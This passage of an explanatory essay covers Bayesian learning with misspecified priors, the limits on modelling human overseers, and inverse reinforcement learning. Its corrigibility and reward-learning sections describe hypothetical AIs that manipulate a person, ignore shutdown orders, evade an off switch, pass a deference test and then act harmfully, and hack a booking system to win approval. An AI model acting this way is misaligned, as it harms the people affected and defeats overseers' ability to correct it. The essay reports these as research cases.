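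Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* makes a similar comparison for the real world. Quantum mechanics limits how many elementary operations a physical system can perform per second, and the limit is proportional to its energy. Entropy limits how many bits it can store. Lloyd applied both limits to the part of the universe that could have affected us since the Big Bang. He found that it can have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, or on 10^120 bits if gravity can store information too. By his deliberately high estimate, all human-made computers had performed at most 10^31 operations in the two years before he wrote.

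Lloyd's figures are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. By the formula he uses, a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, even if all its mass went into computing. A one-kilogram computer would need about 10^69 seconds to simulate the universe's history so far, which has lasted about 4 × 10^17 seconds. *Introducing the Computable Universe* concludes that a computer that simulated the universe would have to be as large as the universe and use as much energy. Running a computer for longer would not help much if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Universal Limits on Computation* finds that any observer could then process only a finite amount of information in the future, roughly as much as Lloyd's figure for the past.

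These limits rule out an exact simulation of everything, but most forecasts do not need one. A coarse model of the weather can predict tomorrow's temperature quite well. The limits matter for the simple-physics objection because that objection places the program that simulates everything exactly in the prior as a hypothesis.

Tegmark sets this difficulty aside because algorithmic information measures a program's size, not its running time. Hutter also sets it aside. He calls quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged matter, a computational nightmare, but says this has no bearing on its status as a theory. Both are right about what they set out to measure, but a short, slow program is of limited use to an agent that needs an answer before the next observation.

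### Knowing the law without its consequences

Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that knows the true physics and the initial conditions but can work out their consequences only very roughly. They call its remaining doubt logical uncertainty. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience.

One test of whether this agent has a realizable prior is the inequality behind the Bayesian guarantees, under which the learner's probability for any data is at least w times the true probability. Suppose an agent in the Life world gives weight one half to the true law and starting pattern, and one half to the hypothesis that the cell it watches behaves like a fair coin. An omniscient Bayesian with this prior would give the actual sequence of states a probability of at least one half, however long the sequence was. After ten ticks, it would be 99.9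 per cent sure of the law.

The agent cannot calculate what the law implies for the cell, so it forecasts 0.5 every time. After 100 ticks, it has given the actual sequence a probability of 2^(−100), which is far below one half. The inequality fails even though the agent wrote down the true law and gave it half the weight, so its prior is not realizable in the sense that matters for the guarantees.

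The agent cannot update properly either. When it sees that the cell is live, it should give the law more weight if the law implied "live" and no weight if the law implied "dead", but it does not know which the law implied. Given enough time and memory, it could work out what the law had implied for some earlier ticks and check this against its records. It might then become almost certain of the law and still be unable to predict the next tick.

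Demski and Garrabrant explain why the agent cannot restore realizability by treating the unknown consequences as further hypotheses, with a prior over mathematical statements that it updates whenever it proves something. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable prior over mathematics therefore contains no correct hypothesis, so realizability fails for mathematics too. The prior's probabilities can also swing wildly as the agent proves more theorems.

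The usual argument for consistent probabilities is that anyone without them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. An agent that is not logically omniscient can always be exploited this way by someone who has worked out more of the logical consequences. Logical induction is a weaker standard that protects the agent only against bettors whose strategies are quick to compute. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as an early attempt at a theory of mathematical uncertainty.

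### No Solomonoff inductor in a simple universe

Kosoy uses the simplicity of physics against the objection. If a program can generate the universe, the universe cannot contain a Solomonoff inductor, because no program can carry out Solomonoff induction. So the learner with the 160,000-bit guarantee cannot exist in the world the guarantee is about. A simple universe could contain a learner that approximates Solomonoff induction within a time limit. But justifying that learner in the same way would require assuming that the universe is easy to compute as well as simple, and Kosoy considers that assumption false.

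She gives the general form of the argument in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). For an agent to come close to the best behaviour under its prior in a reasonable time, each hypothesis usually has to be feasible to simulate. But once the prior is limited to such hypotheses, we no longer have any reason to assume that it includes the true environment.

A speed prior reduces the weight of slow programs without excluding them, so the program for physics keeps a positive weight, but the agent would still have to run it to use it. In the 2016 variant, which divides a program's weight by its running time, 10^120 steps would add only 399 bits to Hutter's 160,000. The penalty could be much larger, because Lloyd counted quantum operations, and the known general methods for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer take exponentially longer as the system grows.

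In an earlier AXRP interview, Kosoy explained why she calls Bayesian agents dogmatic. Every probability distribution that a bounded agent can work with takes little computation, and so does any average of these distributions that the agent can calculate. The agent therefore gives probability one to the claim that the world has low computational complexity, and Kosoy says this claim is wrong.

The charge against a bounded Bayesian is that it rules out any large gain in prediction from extra computing power. Certainty that no program generates the data does not establish this, because anyone certain that a coin is fair is also certain that no program generates the flips. Any rival forecaster who sees the same data can be scored by the probability the rival gave to the data divided by the probability the Bayesian gave. By the Bayesian's own probabilities, this ratio is a martingale that starts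 at one, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,024 is at most one in 1,024. The Bayesian is therefore at least 99.9 per cent sure that the rival will never get ten bits ahead, even if the rival has far more computing power.

This confidence is badly misplaced in some worlds. If the data are the Bayesian's own bad sequence, a supercomputer programmed with the rule that generates the sequence gains at least one bit on the Bayesian with every symbol, so it is at least ten bits ahead after ten symbols.

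Demski and Garrabrant offer a way to avoid the charge by treating the weights as degrees of trust in rival predictors instead of beliefs about the world. This defence works for prediction, but it means giving up the claim behind the simple-physics objection, that the true world is in the agent's prior.

Whether a bounded Bayesian's certainty is false in our world depends on what the agent observes. An agent that only watches a thermometer may never meet a pattern it lacks the computing power to predict, but one that reads the output of computers much faster than itself probably meets such patterns all the time, even if the laws of physics take few bits to write down.

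## Why can an AI not represent its human overseer exactly?

A human overseer checks an AI's work, corrects it and can switch it off. Unlike a faster computer, she may need less computation than the AI trying to predict her, so the AI might have time to run an exact model of her. But the AI cannot see the state of her brain, and she reacts to what it tells her. Better hardware and instruments could remove much of the difficulty, though her reactions can rule out an exact model no matter how large the AI becomes. Many AIs also learn their goals from people, so they have to do more than predict what people will do.

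### Simulating a brain

Nobody knows how much computation the brain performs. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from rat brain tissue that a synapse (the connection between two nerve cells) can store about 4.7 bits. At that rate, the 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in a human brain would store roughly 60 to 600 terabytes.

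Reproducing one particular person may take much more computation than matching the brain's general performance. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the firing of every nerve cell would take about 10^18 operations per second, and that simulating the electrical activity within each cell would take 10^22. A data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 10^20, which is ample for the simpler simulation but a hundred times too little for the more detailed one.

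A large enough AI could, in principle, simulate its overseer. But a Bayesian has to compare many hypotheses, and if the AI is unsure about just 100 bits of the wiring in the overseer's brain, it has about 10^30 possible brains to simulate.

The AI also cannot infer her brain's state from her behaviour. If she chose between two options every second for 80 years, her choices would reveal at most 2.5 billion bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Bartol's figure implies her synapses can hold. Speech and writing reveal more, and a future scanner might read the synapses directly, so this limit is mostly practical. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly, even in principle, but there is little evidence that people's decisions depend on detail that fine.

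Lack of access to the overseer's brain limits what the AI can learn about her, but it does not make the AI's prior misspecified. As with the litre of air, a short rule can assign some probability to every state her brain might be in.

### An overseer who runs a copy of the AI

The overseer reacts to what the AI tells her. As with the box that contradicts every announcement, the AI can avoid part of this problem by using hypotheses that take its own outputs as inputs. For example, the hypothesis "If she sees plan A, she will approve it" requires the AI to simulate her, but not itself.

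This no longer works if she runs the AI herself. Suppose she gives a copy of the AI a slightly different version of the problem, and approves the original plan only if the copy's answer is consistent with it. To predict exactly whether she will approve, the AI has to work out the copy's answer. This may take as long as making a full decision itself, which leaves no time to simulate her or choose a plan. More computing time would not help, because the copy would use more too.

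Feedback is therefore an obstacle in principle only when her behaviour depends on a calculation about as long as the AI's own and the AI has no shortcut. An overseer without a computer cannot run the AI. She probably relies on a few expectations about it, such as that it tends to be too confident about dates, and a large AI can easily store those. Even if she runs a copy of the AI, the AI may know from experience that the copy agrees with it nine times in ten, which is enough for a good probabilistic forecast.

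### The same behaviour, opposite wants

An AI that learns its goals from people must infer what they want as well as predict what they will do. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from their behaviour. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. This inference is difficult because people make mistakes, so their behaviour reflects both their wants and their errors.

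Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether behaviour alone can separate what a person wants from how they act on it. They assumed that the AI knows exactly what the person will do in every situation. The AI then has to split this behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns wants into actions, including any irrationality.

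For example, suppose Ann smokes whenever someone offers her a cigarette. Each row of the table explains this perfectly.

| What Ann wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke | Takes the action she wants most | Smokes |
| Not to smoke | Takes the action she wants least | Smokes |
| Nothing in particular | Smokes regardless of what she wants | Smokes |
| To be healthy | Gives in to cravings | Smokes |

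Explanations like the first three exist for any behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring the simplest explanation, as a Bayesian normally would, does not help identify what a person wants. Suppose the shortest description of everything Ann does is 1,000 bits long. Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour must take about that many bits or more. "Ann wants whatever she does" takes only a few more than 1,000. A sensible account of her wants and weaknesses might take 1,200, and a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit would then make it about 2^200 times less likely than the first explanation. More data cannot correct this, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the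 sensible account also adds only a few bits. If it adds five, the reversed account, in which Ann wants the opposite of what she really wants, will always have one thirty-second of the weight of the true one.

The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much detail such an account would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers' wants would have to include the size of this difference and the reason for it. People also disagree, both within and between cultures, about which choices are irrational.

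In Ann's case, the AI's prior is correctly specified because the true explanation is in its hypothesis class, and the AI predicts her perfectly. But the Bayesian guarantees cover only predictions, so the AI may forever be wrong about what she wants, just as an agent playing against its twin may never learn whether it controls both moves.

Looking inside a person's head might help, but only if we could tell what each part of her thinking represents. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one possible pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could read her thoughts as a computer program,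 we could see which estimate she used. But the parts of a brain aren't labeled, so we would first have to work out which part of the program represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner.

The paper's solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives.

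The problem gets worse when the AI can change the person it is learning from. Suppose an AI is 99 per cent sure that a woman's present aims are what she really wants. It gives the other 1 per cent to the hypothesis that whatever she pursued after being manipulated would be what she really wanted. If the AI leaves her alone, she gets 10 points. If it manipulates her, she will pursue something easy, worth 9.95 points by her present aims but 20 under the other hypothesis. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 20, or about 10.05, so the AI manipulates her because this is more than 10.

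People who know that an AI is learning from them can also make their goals easier to infer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is best under two different goals. A person with the first goal would always turn left, while a person with the second would be equally happy to turn left or right. If both goals start out equally likely and the AI sees a left turn, its belief in the first goal rises only to two thirds, even if it assumes that people never make mistakes. But a person with the second goal can choose to turn right to teach the AI the difference, and a left turn then identifies the first goal. The human's model of the AI helps here, although the AI also has to know that she is teaching it.

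### How wrong can the model of a person be?

In practice, researchers choose a behavioural model, a rule for how wants produce actions, and use it to infer what people want from what they do. The simplest rule is that people always do what is best for them. Another rule, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes and assumes only that people take better actions more often. It makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Both rules are false of real people, so the method's usefulness depends on how much error it can tolerate.

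In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors leave the inferred reward sound. A learner that assumes perfect choices has no guarantee under any error, but one that uses the Boltzmann model still identifies the best course of action if, in every situation, the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often.

But the learner may rank the other options wrongly. Suppose someone chooses her favourite of three options 60 per cent of the time, her second favourite 10 per cent and her least favourite 30 per cent. The learner correctly identifies the favourite but puts the other two in the wrong order. It is guaranteed to get the whole ranking right only if β is the one thing it has wrong.

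Neither model is robust to an error in the discount rate, which is how much less a person cares about a reward for each step they have to wait. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means the two rankings are unrelated. It proves that if the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct rate to give nearly correct results.

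An example based on theirs shows how this happens. A woman can go straight to her destination, which is worth 1 point to her, or take a two-stage detour, which is worth nothing. She goes straight. Each step of waiting multiplies a reward's value to her by 0.99, but the learner believes the figure is 0.98. The learner could infer that the first stage of the detour is worth −980 points to her and the second 1,000. At 0.98, the detour would be worth −980 + 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, less than going straight, which fits her choice. At 0.99, it would be worth −980 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10. An AI that combined the inferred rewards with the correct figure of 0.99 would take the detour she does not want.

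The same thing happens if the learner is wrong about what actions lead to. For example, a person who steps to the right on ice might be equally likely to land straight to the right or on either diagonal. A reward of 1 for every landing gives the step an average reward of 1, and so does a reward of −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. The learner can't tell from the person's behaviour on the ice which reward is correct, but on dry ground, where a step to the right always lands straight to the right, the first rewards the step and the second penalises it.

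These are worst cases. A learner biased toward small, simple rewards would not infer a penalty of 980 points that almost exactly cancels a gain of 1,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward functions the learner considers might exclude such examples, but they point out that the restricted set must then contain the true reward. This is the realizability condition again, applied to what people want.

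*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, though it too began with a bad case. Suppose a man picks a number between 0 and 1. He likes low numbers, but has a weakness for a tiny range next to 1. The learner's model of someone who likes low numbers predicts his behaviour almost exactly. But if the learner sees a single choice and it falls in that range, the learner will conclude that he likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues proved that someone like this exists for any data set, as long as actions can vary continuously. They consider the case unlikely, because the man's quirk has to lie exactly where the data are.

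They then proved a bound for better-behaved people:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the extra log loss per action from predicting the person with the assumed model instead of the true one. The constant c measures how sharply the evidence favours one reward over its neighbours. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the typical error is at most about 0.2. The bound requires that as the reward rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that even a sensible walker violates this condition on one three-by-three grid.

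One test of this idea used three grid worlds of 8 by 4 squares. A simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or a nearer stop worth 1, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. The simulated people either underestimated that 30 per cent chance or cared too little about the future.

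In a second set of tests, the learner had to infer the position of a landing pad in the video game Lunar Lander. For one test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads off to one side. They trained a program to imitate the players, then changed the learner's model of the player step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. In all these tests, the inferred reward improved as the model of the person improved, and small errors in the model never produced large errors in the reward.

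Each of these learners had only one number to infer, whereas Skalse and Abate's counterexamples depend on being able to change many rewards at once, so the two sets of results are compatible. When researchers know nearly everything about what someone wants, a roughly correct model of her mistakes may be enough to infer the rest. But nobody has reduced human values in general to a few unknown numbers.

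A wrong model of someone's mistakes can also do more damage than the mistakes themselves. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared learners that knew a simulated person's kind of irrationality with learners that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did much more harm than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward because she could not see a larger one further away. The Boltzmann learner concluded that the two rewards were worth nearly the same to her.

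### When an AI stops deferring

Mistakes about what people want matter less if people can correct them. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI that is unsure what its overseer wants can have a reason to let her switch it off, because her order is evidence that carrying on would be bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how this reason disappears when the AI's assumptions are wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory in which a human and an AI work towards a reward that only the human knows.)

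In Carey's example, an AI can follow a safe plan worth 1 point or a risky one. The risky plan is worth 2 points in half of all cases and −50 in the rest, and only the human knows which kind of case it is. One AI in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it believes the risky plan is worth 54 points in the bad case. This AI prefers the risky plan in both cases, so nothing the human says can change its choice. The error causes a loss of 50 points in 5 per cent of games, or 2.5 points on average. Since no game can earn more than 2 points, the human's expected score is negative whatever orders she gives.

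An off switch does not help if the faulty AI decides whether to obey it. If engineers build the switch so that the AI cannot refuse, the human can order the safe plan, shut down any AI that ignores her, and expect 0.9 points. But if the AI can avoid the situations in which the switch works, a faulty one will avoid them, and the expected loss returns.

Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. Suppose the AI has the right reward function but gives the bad case a probability of zero. It will treat an order to follow the safe plan as a mistake by the human, however often she repeats it. If it instead gives the bad case a probability of one in a thousand, and believes that she picks between the two orders at random 1 per cent of the time, a single order for the safe plan raises the probability of the bad case to about 17 per cent. The expected value of the risky plan then falls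 to about −6.6 points, and the AI obeys. In this example, the AI defers only if its prior gives the truth some probability, but a small probability is enough.

One safeguard is for the AI to follow orders for a while, test how well its model predicts them, and defer permanently if the model does badly. Carey describes an AI that would pass this test and still do harm. It treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and its predictions look perfect because the human always orders the good one. When it starts acting on its own, it takes the bad one every time. Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The AI must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module.

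### Are approximate models of people good enough?

Researchers don't expect to model human behaviour exactly. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would amount to knowing how to build a general artificial intelligence. Inverse reinforcement learning could still work if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward.

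Approximate models of human behavior have recently become much better. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The table converts each model's score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) it gave to the choices people made.

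| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choosing among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It reproduced both average behaviour and differences between people, such as how much they plan ahead. Some human choices may be close to random, so a figure of 64 per cent does not mean that Centaur is wrong a third of the time.

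Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to pick a particular option, and found that Centaur often kept choosing as people had in the original experiments. This suggests it was partly relying on patterns in the data instead of understanding the task. Such a model may fail to predict people's behavior when an AI puts them in situations that no experiment has covered.

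Even a perfect Centaur would only provide a complete forecast of behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann assumed from the start. It would not separate what people want from their mistakes. The experiments could help with that, because in many of them the researchers decided which choices earned points and could see how far people fell short. But using them this way requires the normative assumption that the participants wanted the points.

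Anca Dragan, who worked on several of these studies and later led AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, now worries mainly that developers have no reliable way to turn what a model has learned about people's wants into the goal it is trained to pursue. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalled that around 2015 she worried about a robot that is told to clean a room and destroys a carefully built house of cards because it has not learned that people care about such things, which language models now have.

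She thinks asking the model is promising, but its answers are not stable enough. In one of her examples, a model was asked whether it would make people falsely believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It said no when it had to explain its answer and yes when it did not. Developers therefore still train models on human approval, which can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the AI hacks the booking system to replace someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and approves.

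In Dragan's argument, modeling the overseer's brain exactly matters less, since an AI may know that the user would object to the hack. But a misspecified model of people is still part of the problem. Training on approval treats a thumbs-up as a sign that the user got what they wanted, when it only reflects what they could see. Dragan recommends that AIs remain uncertain about the reward instead of settling on a single best guess. This would help in situations that never came up in training, but she warns that it would not help if the feedback is systematically wrong.

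## What happens to a Bayesian whose prior leaves out the truth?

A misspecified prior, such as a wrong model of a person, may do little harm or a great deal. A learner whose prior leaves out the truth has no guarantee that its forecasts will converge to the true probabilities. It still has a weaker guarantee about its total log loss, which holds in any environment.

### The bound that survives

The proof takes two lines. It starts from the dominance inequality, which holds for every hypothesis h in the class and not only for the true one. If w(h) is the prior weight of h and ξ is the mixture, then for every sequence of observations x,

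ξ(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x), and therefore

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log h(x) − log w(h).

The left side of the second line is the mixture's total log loss, and −log h(x) is the total log loss of h, so the mixture's regret relative to h is at most −log w(h). The proof doesn't refer to the true environment, so the bound holds even if the class leaves it out.

The forecaster with three coins gave the three-quarters hypothesis a prior weight of one quarter, so the forecaster's loss can never exceed that hypothesis's loss by more than two bits. On the ten flips with eight heads, the hypothesis's loss is 7.3 bits and the forecaster's is 8.9. The two-bit limit would still hold after a billion flips, even if an adversary chose every flip to make the forecaster do badly.

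This bound lets Demski and Garrabrant treat the hypotheses as experts and the weights as trust in them. When an expert gives the observed outcome a probability of 0.8 and the mixture gives it 0.4, the expert gains one bit on the mixture and Bayes' rule doubles its weight. When its lead reaches the bound, its weight is one and the mixture's predictions are the same as the expert's.

On this reading, using the Solomonoff prior means assuming that all rival predictors are computable, not that the world is. This assumption is much easier to defend, since any rival predictor also has to compute its predictions.

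Doing about as well as every rival does not guarantee that a mixture's forecasts converge to the truth. Sterkenburg points out that they may fail to converge even when the forecasts of one of its members do. Suppose the data are an endless string of ones, and a mixture starts with equal weight on two experts. Both give the first symbol probability 1 of being a one. After that, the steady expert gives the t-th symbol a probability of 1 − 1/t of being a one, which approaches 1. The erratic expert gives a one probability 1 at every position except 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives probability one half. After 1,024 symbols, each expert has a total log loss of exactly ten bits. The mixture therefore keeps giving the erratic expert substantial weight, and its forecasts at those positions approach two thirds instead of 1.

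The bound also requires every hypothesis to have positive weight, which is possible only if the class is countable. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, constructs an uncountable class on which every Bayesian does badly. The construction starts with a coin that shows 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. For each typical sequence of flips, the class contains a hypothesis that uses the coin's probabilities while the data follow that sequence, and predicts the symbol 2 forever once they depart from it.

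Each hypothesis loses about 0.92 bits per symbol on its own sequence, as does a forecaster who uses the coin's probabilities throughout. But a Bayesian must divide the prior weight among all the sequences, and the hypotheses that still match after n symbols typically share a weight of only about 2^(−0.92n). This adds another 0.92 bits per symbol to the Bayesian's loss. After 1,000 symbols, the forecaster who uses the coin's probabilities has lost about 918 bits, and the Bayesian has lost, on average, at least 1,837. A forecaster who gave the three symbols equal probability would have lost 1,585 bits.

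Ryabko had shown earlier that this cannot happen when the truth is in the class. If some predictor can learn every environment in a class, then some Bayesian mixture over that class can too. When the truth is outside the class, the predictor that competes best with a set of hypotheses may not be an average of them. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) explains that one would have to boost the probabilities these hypotheses give to the data, which would spoil the forecasts for other classes.

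### Runs that double in length

A learner can keep its total loss within the bound while its forecasts never settle. For example, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies Laplace's rule to a coin that lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. Laplace's rule gives the forecasts of a Bayesian who believes the coin has a fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely.

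| Flips so far | Heads | Tails | Probability of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

After 15 flips, the rule gives tails a probability of 11/17, but the next 16 flips are all heads. They raise the probability it gives heads to 2/3, just before the coin switches back to tails. The forecast swings between about one third and two thirds forever, and each swing takes twice as long as the one before.

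After 63 flips, Laplace's rule has a log loss of 60.6 bits, slightly less than the 63 bits for a forecaster who always says one half and close to the 57.9 for the best fixed bias. These comparisons show little sign of trouble, but all three scores are poor for such a simple pattern. A forecaster who starts at one half and then gives each flip a 90 per cent chance of matching the one before loses only about 26 bits.

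### Where the weights settle

Forecasts are much better behaved if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the weight of a misspecified prior then ends up on the hypotheses nearest the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from using a hypothesis instead of the true probabilities.

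Suppose the three-coin forecaster's coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. On average, the hypothesis of one half loses 0.029 bits per flip more than the truth does, and three quarters loses 0.078 more. The difference is 0.049 bits per flip, so after 1,000 flips the odds typically favour one half over three quarters by a factor of about 2^49. The "nearest" hypothesis is the one with the lowest divergence from the truth, which is not always the numerically closest. If the true rate were 0.628, three quarters would be the closer number, but one half would have the lower divergence, and the odds would still come to favour it.

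Two hypotheses can also tie, and Berk showed that the weights then need not converge to anything. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2017) examines an agent who is sure that a fair coin is biased one way or the other. In a simple version, the agent allows only two rates of heads, one quarter and three quarters. The odds between them are 3 to the power of the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 10,000 flips, that difference is typically around 100, so the odds are around 10^47 to one.

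After 10,000 flips, there is about a 96 per cent chance that the agent is more than 99 per cent sure of one of the two hypotheses, even though they are equally wrong. Luck determines which one it favours, and the favourite keeps changing, at longer and longer intervals. The agent is also badly calibrated, because when it gives heads a 75 per cent chance, heads comes up only half the time. Autzen proves that an agent who allows every rate except those within some fixed distance of one half also becomes nearly certain that the coin is biased in one particular direction. If the allowed rates come closer to one half on one side than on the other, the agent settles on the closer side.

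*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended Berk's result to much larger classes, again under conditions on the prior. These conditions matter in practice. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) simulated a standard regression problem in which the models assumed constant noise but the real noise varied. As the data accumulated, the weight moved to increasingly complex models, which were also increasingly bad. This can happen because an average of wrong hypotheses may predict better than any of them. For example, if the true rate is 0.6, forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8 are both wrong, but their average is right. Bayes' rule weights a complex model by how well its averaged forecasts predict the data, so the model can gain weight even if every individual hypothesis in it is poor.

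Most of an embedded agent's observations are not independent draws. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) proved a similar result for data with complicated dependencies. He mainly requires that each hypothesis's average extra loss per observation converge to a fixed rate, and also that the prior not put too much weight on hypotheses for which it converges slowly. The learner's weight then concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest rates, and the lowest rate limits how far the learner's forecasts can remain from the truth. For the three-coin forecaster and the 60 per cent coin, the theorem allows an eventual error of up to about 0.14 in the probability of heads, while the actual error is 0.1.

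The doubling runs violate the main requirement. After each long run of tails, the hypothesis with the lowest average loss is that the coin lands heads a third of the time, and after each long run of heads, it is that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. Shalizi finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed when a hypothesis's past performance doesn't predict its future performance. An agent cannot confirm that Shalizi's conditions hold by examining only its own prior, because they also depend on the environment.

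### Good forecasts from wrong explanations

In Shalizi's main example, every hypothesis is false, but the forecasts converge to the truth. A machine repeatedly flips a fair coin, writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails, so ones always come in blocks of even length. In each of the learner's hypotheses, the next symbol depends on some fixed number of previous symbols, and both symbols always have a probability above zero. None of them can be right. If a hypothesis uses only the last 20 symbols and all of them are ones, those symbols don't determine whether the length of the block so far is odd or even.

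That happens only about once in a thousand symbols, and even less often with a longer memory. The learner's weight never stops moving to hypotheses with longer memories, and its forecasts get arbitrarily close to the truth. But the learner will always conclude that the string 010 can occur, because every hypothesis gives it some probability, even though the machine can never produce it. Other statistical methods can work out the machine's structure from the same data.

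Demski and Garrabrant warn that even a simple statistic such as an average can be arbitrarily wrong. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 insurance claims cost $100 and the other costs $10 million. The true average is about $10,100. An insurer assumes that the logarithms of the claims follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and learns only the curve's centre. The best-fitting curve implies an average claim of about $167. If the rare claim cost ten times as much, the true average would be nearly ten times as high, but the insurer's estimate would rise by less than a dollar.

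Hidden quantities are harder to check, because the learner never observes them. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* describes a model that uses drink purchases to infer customers' preferences, but has no data on the weather. Customers prefer cold drinks on warm days, so the model will attribute their choices to anything that varies with the temperature. For example, if the shop charges more for cold drinks in summer, the model may conclude that customers like high prices. It will predict sales well while prices rise and fall with the temperature, but not if the shop raises them in January.

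Steinhardt also describes fitting a straight line to a curve. If the curve is y = x² and the data lie between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and predicts about 10 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. If the data lie between 9 and 10, the best slope is 19. More data from the same range would not help, since no slope is correct everywhere. One commenter objected that a capable learner would also try a quadratic curve and find that it fits. Widening the class works when the new class contains the truth, but in Shalizi's example each longer memory only gives another false hypothesis.

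Another commenter uses the eye colours of siblings to show how a learner can get causes wrong. The colours are correlated because the children share parents. A learner whose hypotheses leave out the parents can explain the correlation only by supposing that one child's eye colour influences the other's. It can predict the second child's eye colour from the first's as well as anyone, but it will expect that giving one child coloured contact lenses will change the other's chances of having brown eyes.

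### Acting on a misspecified prior

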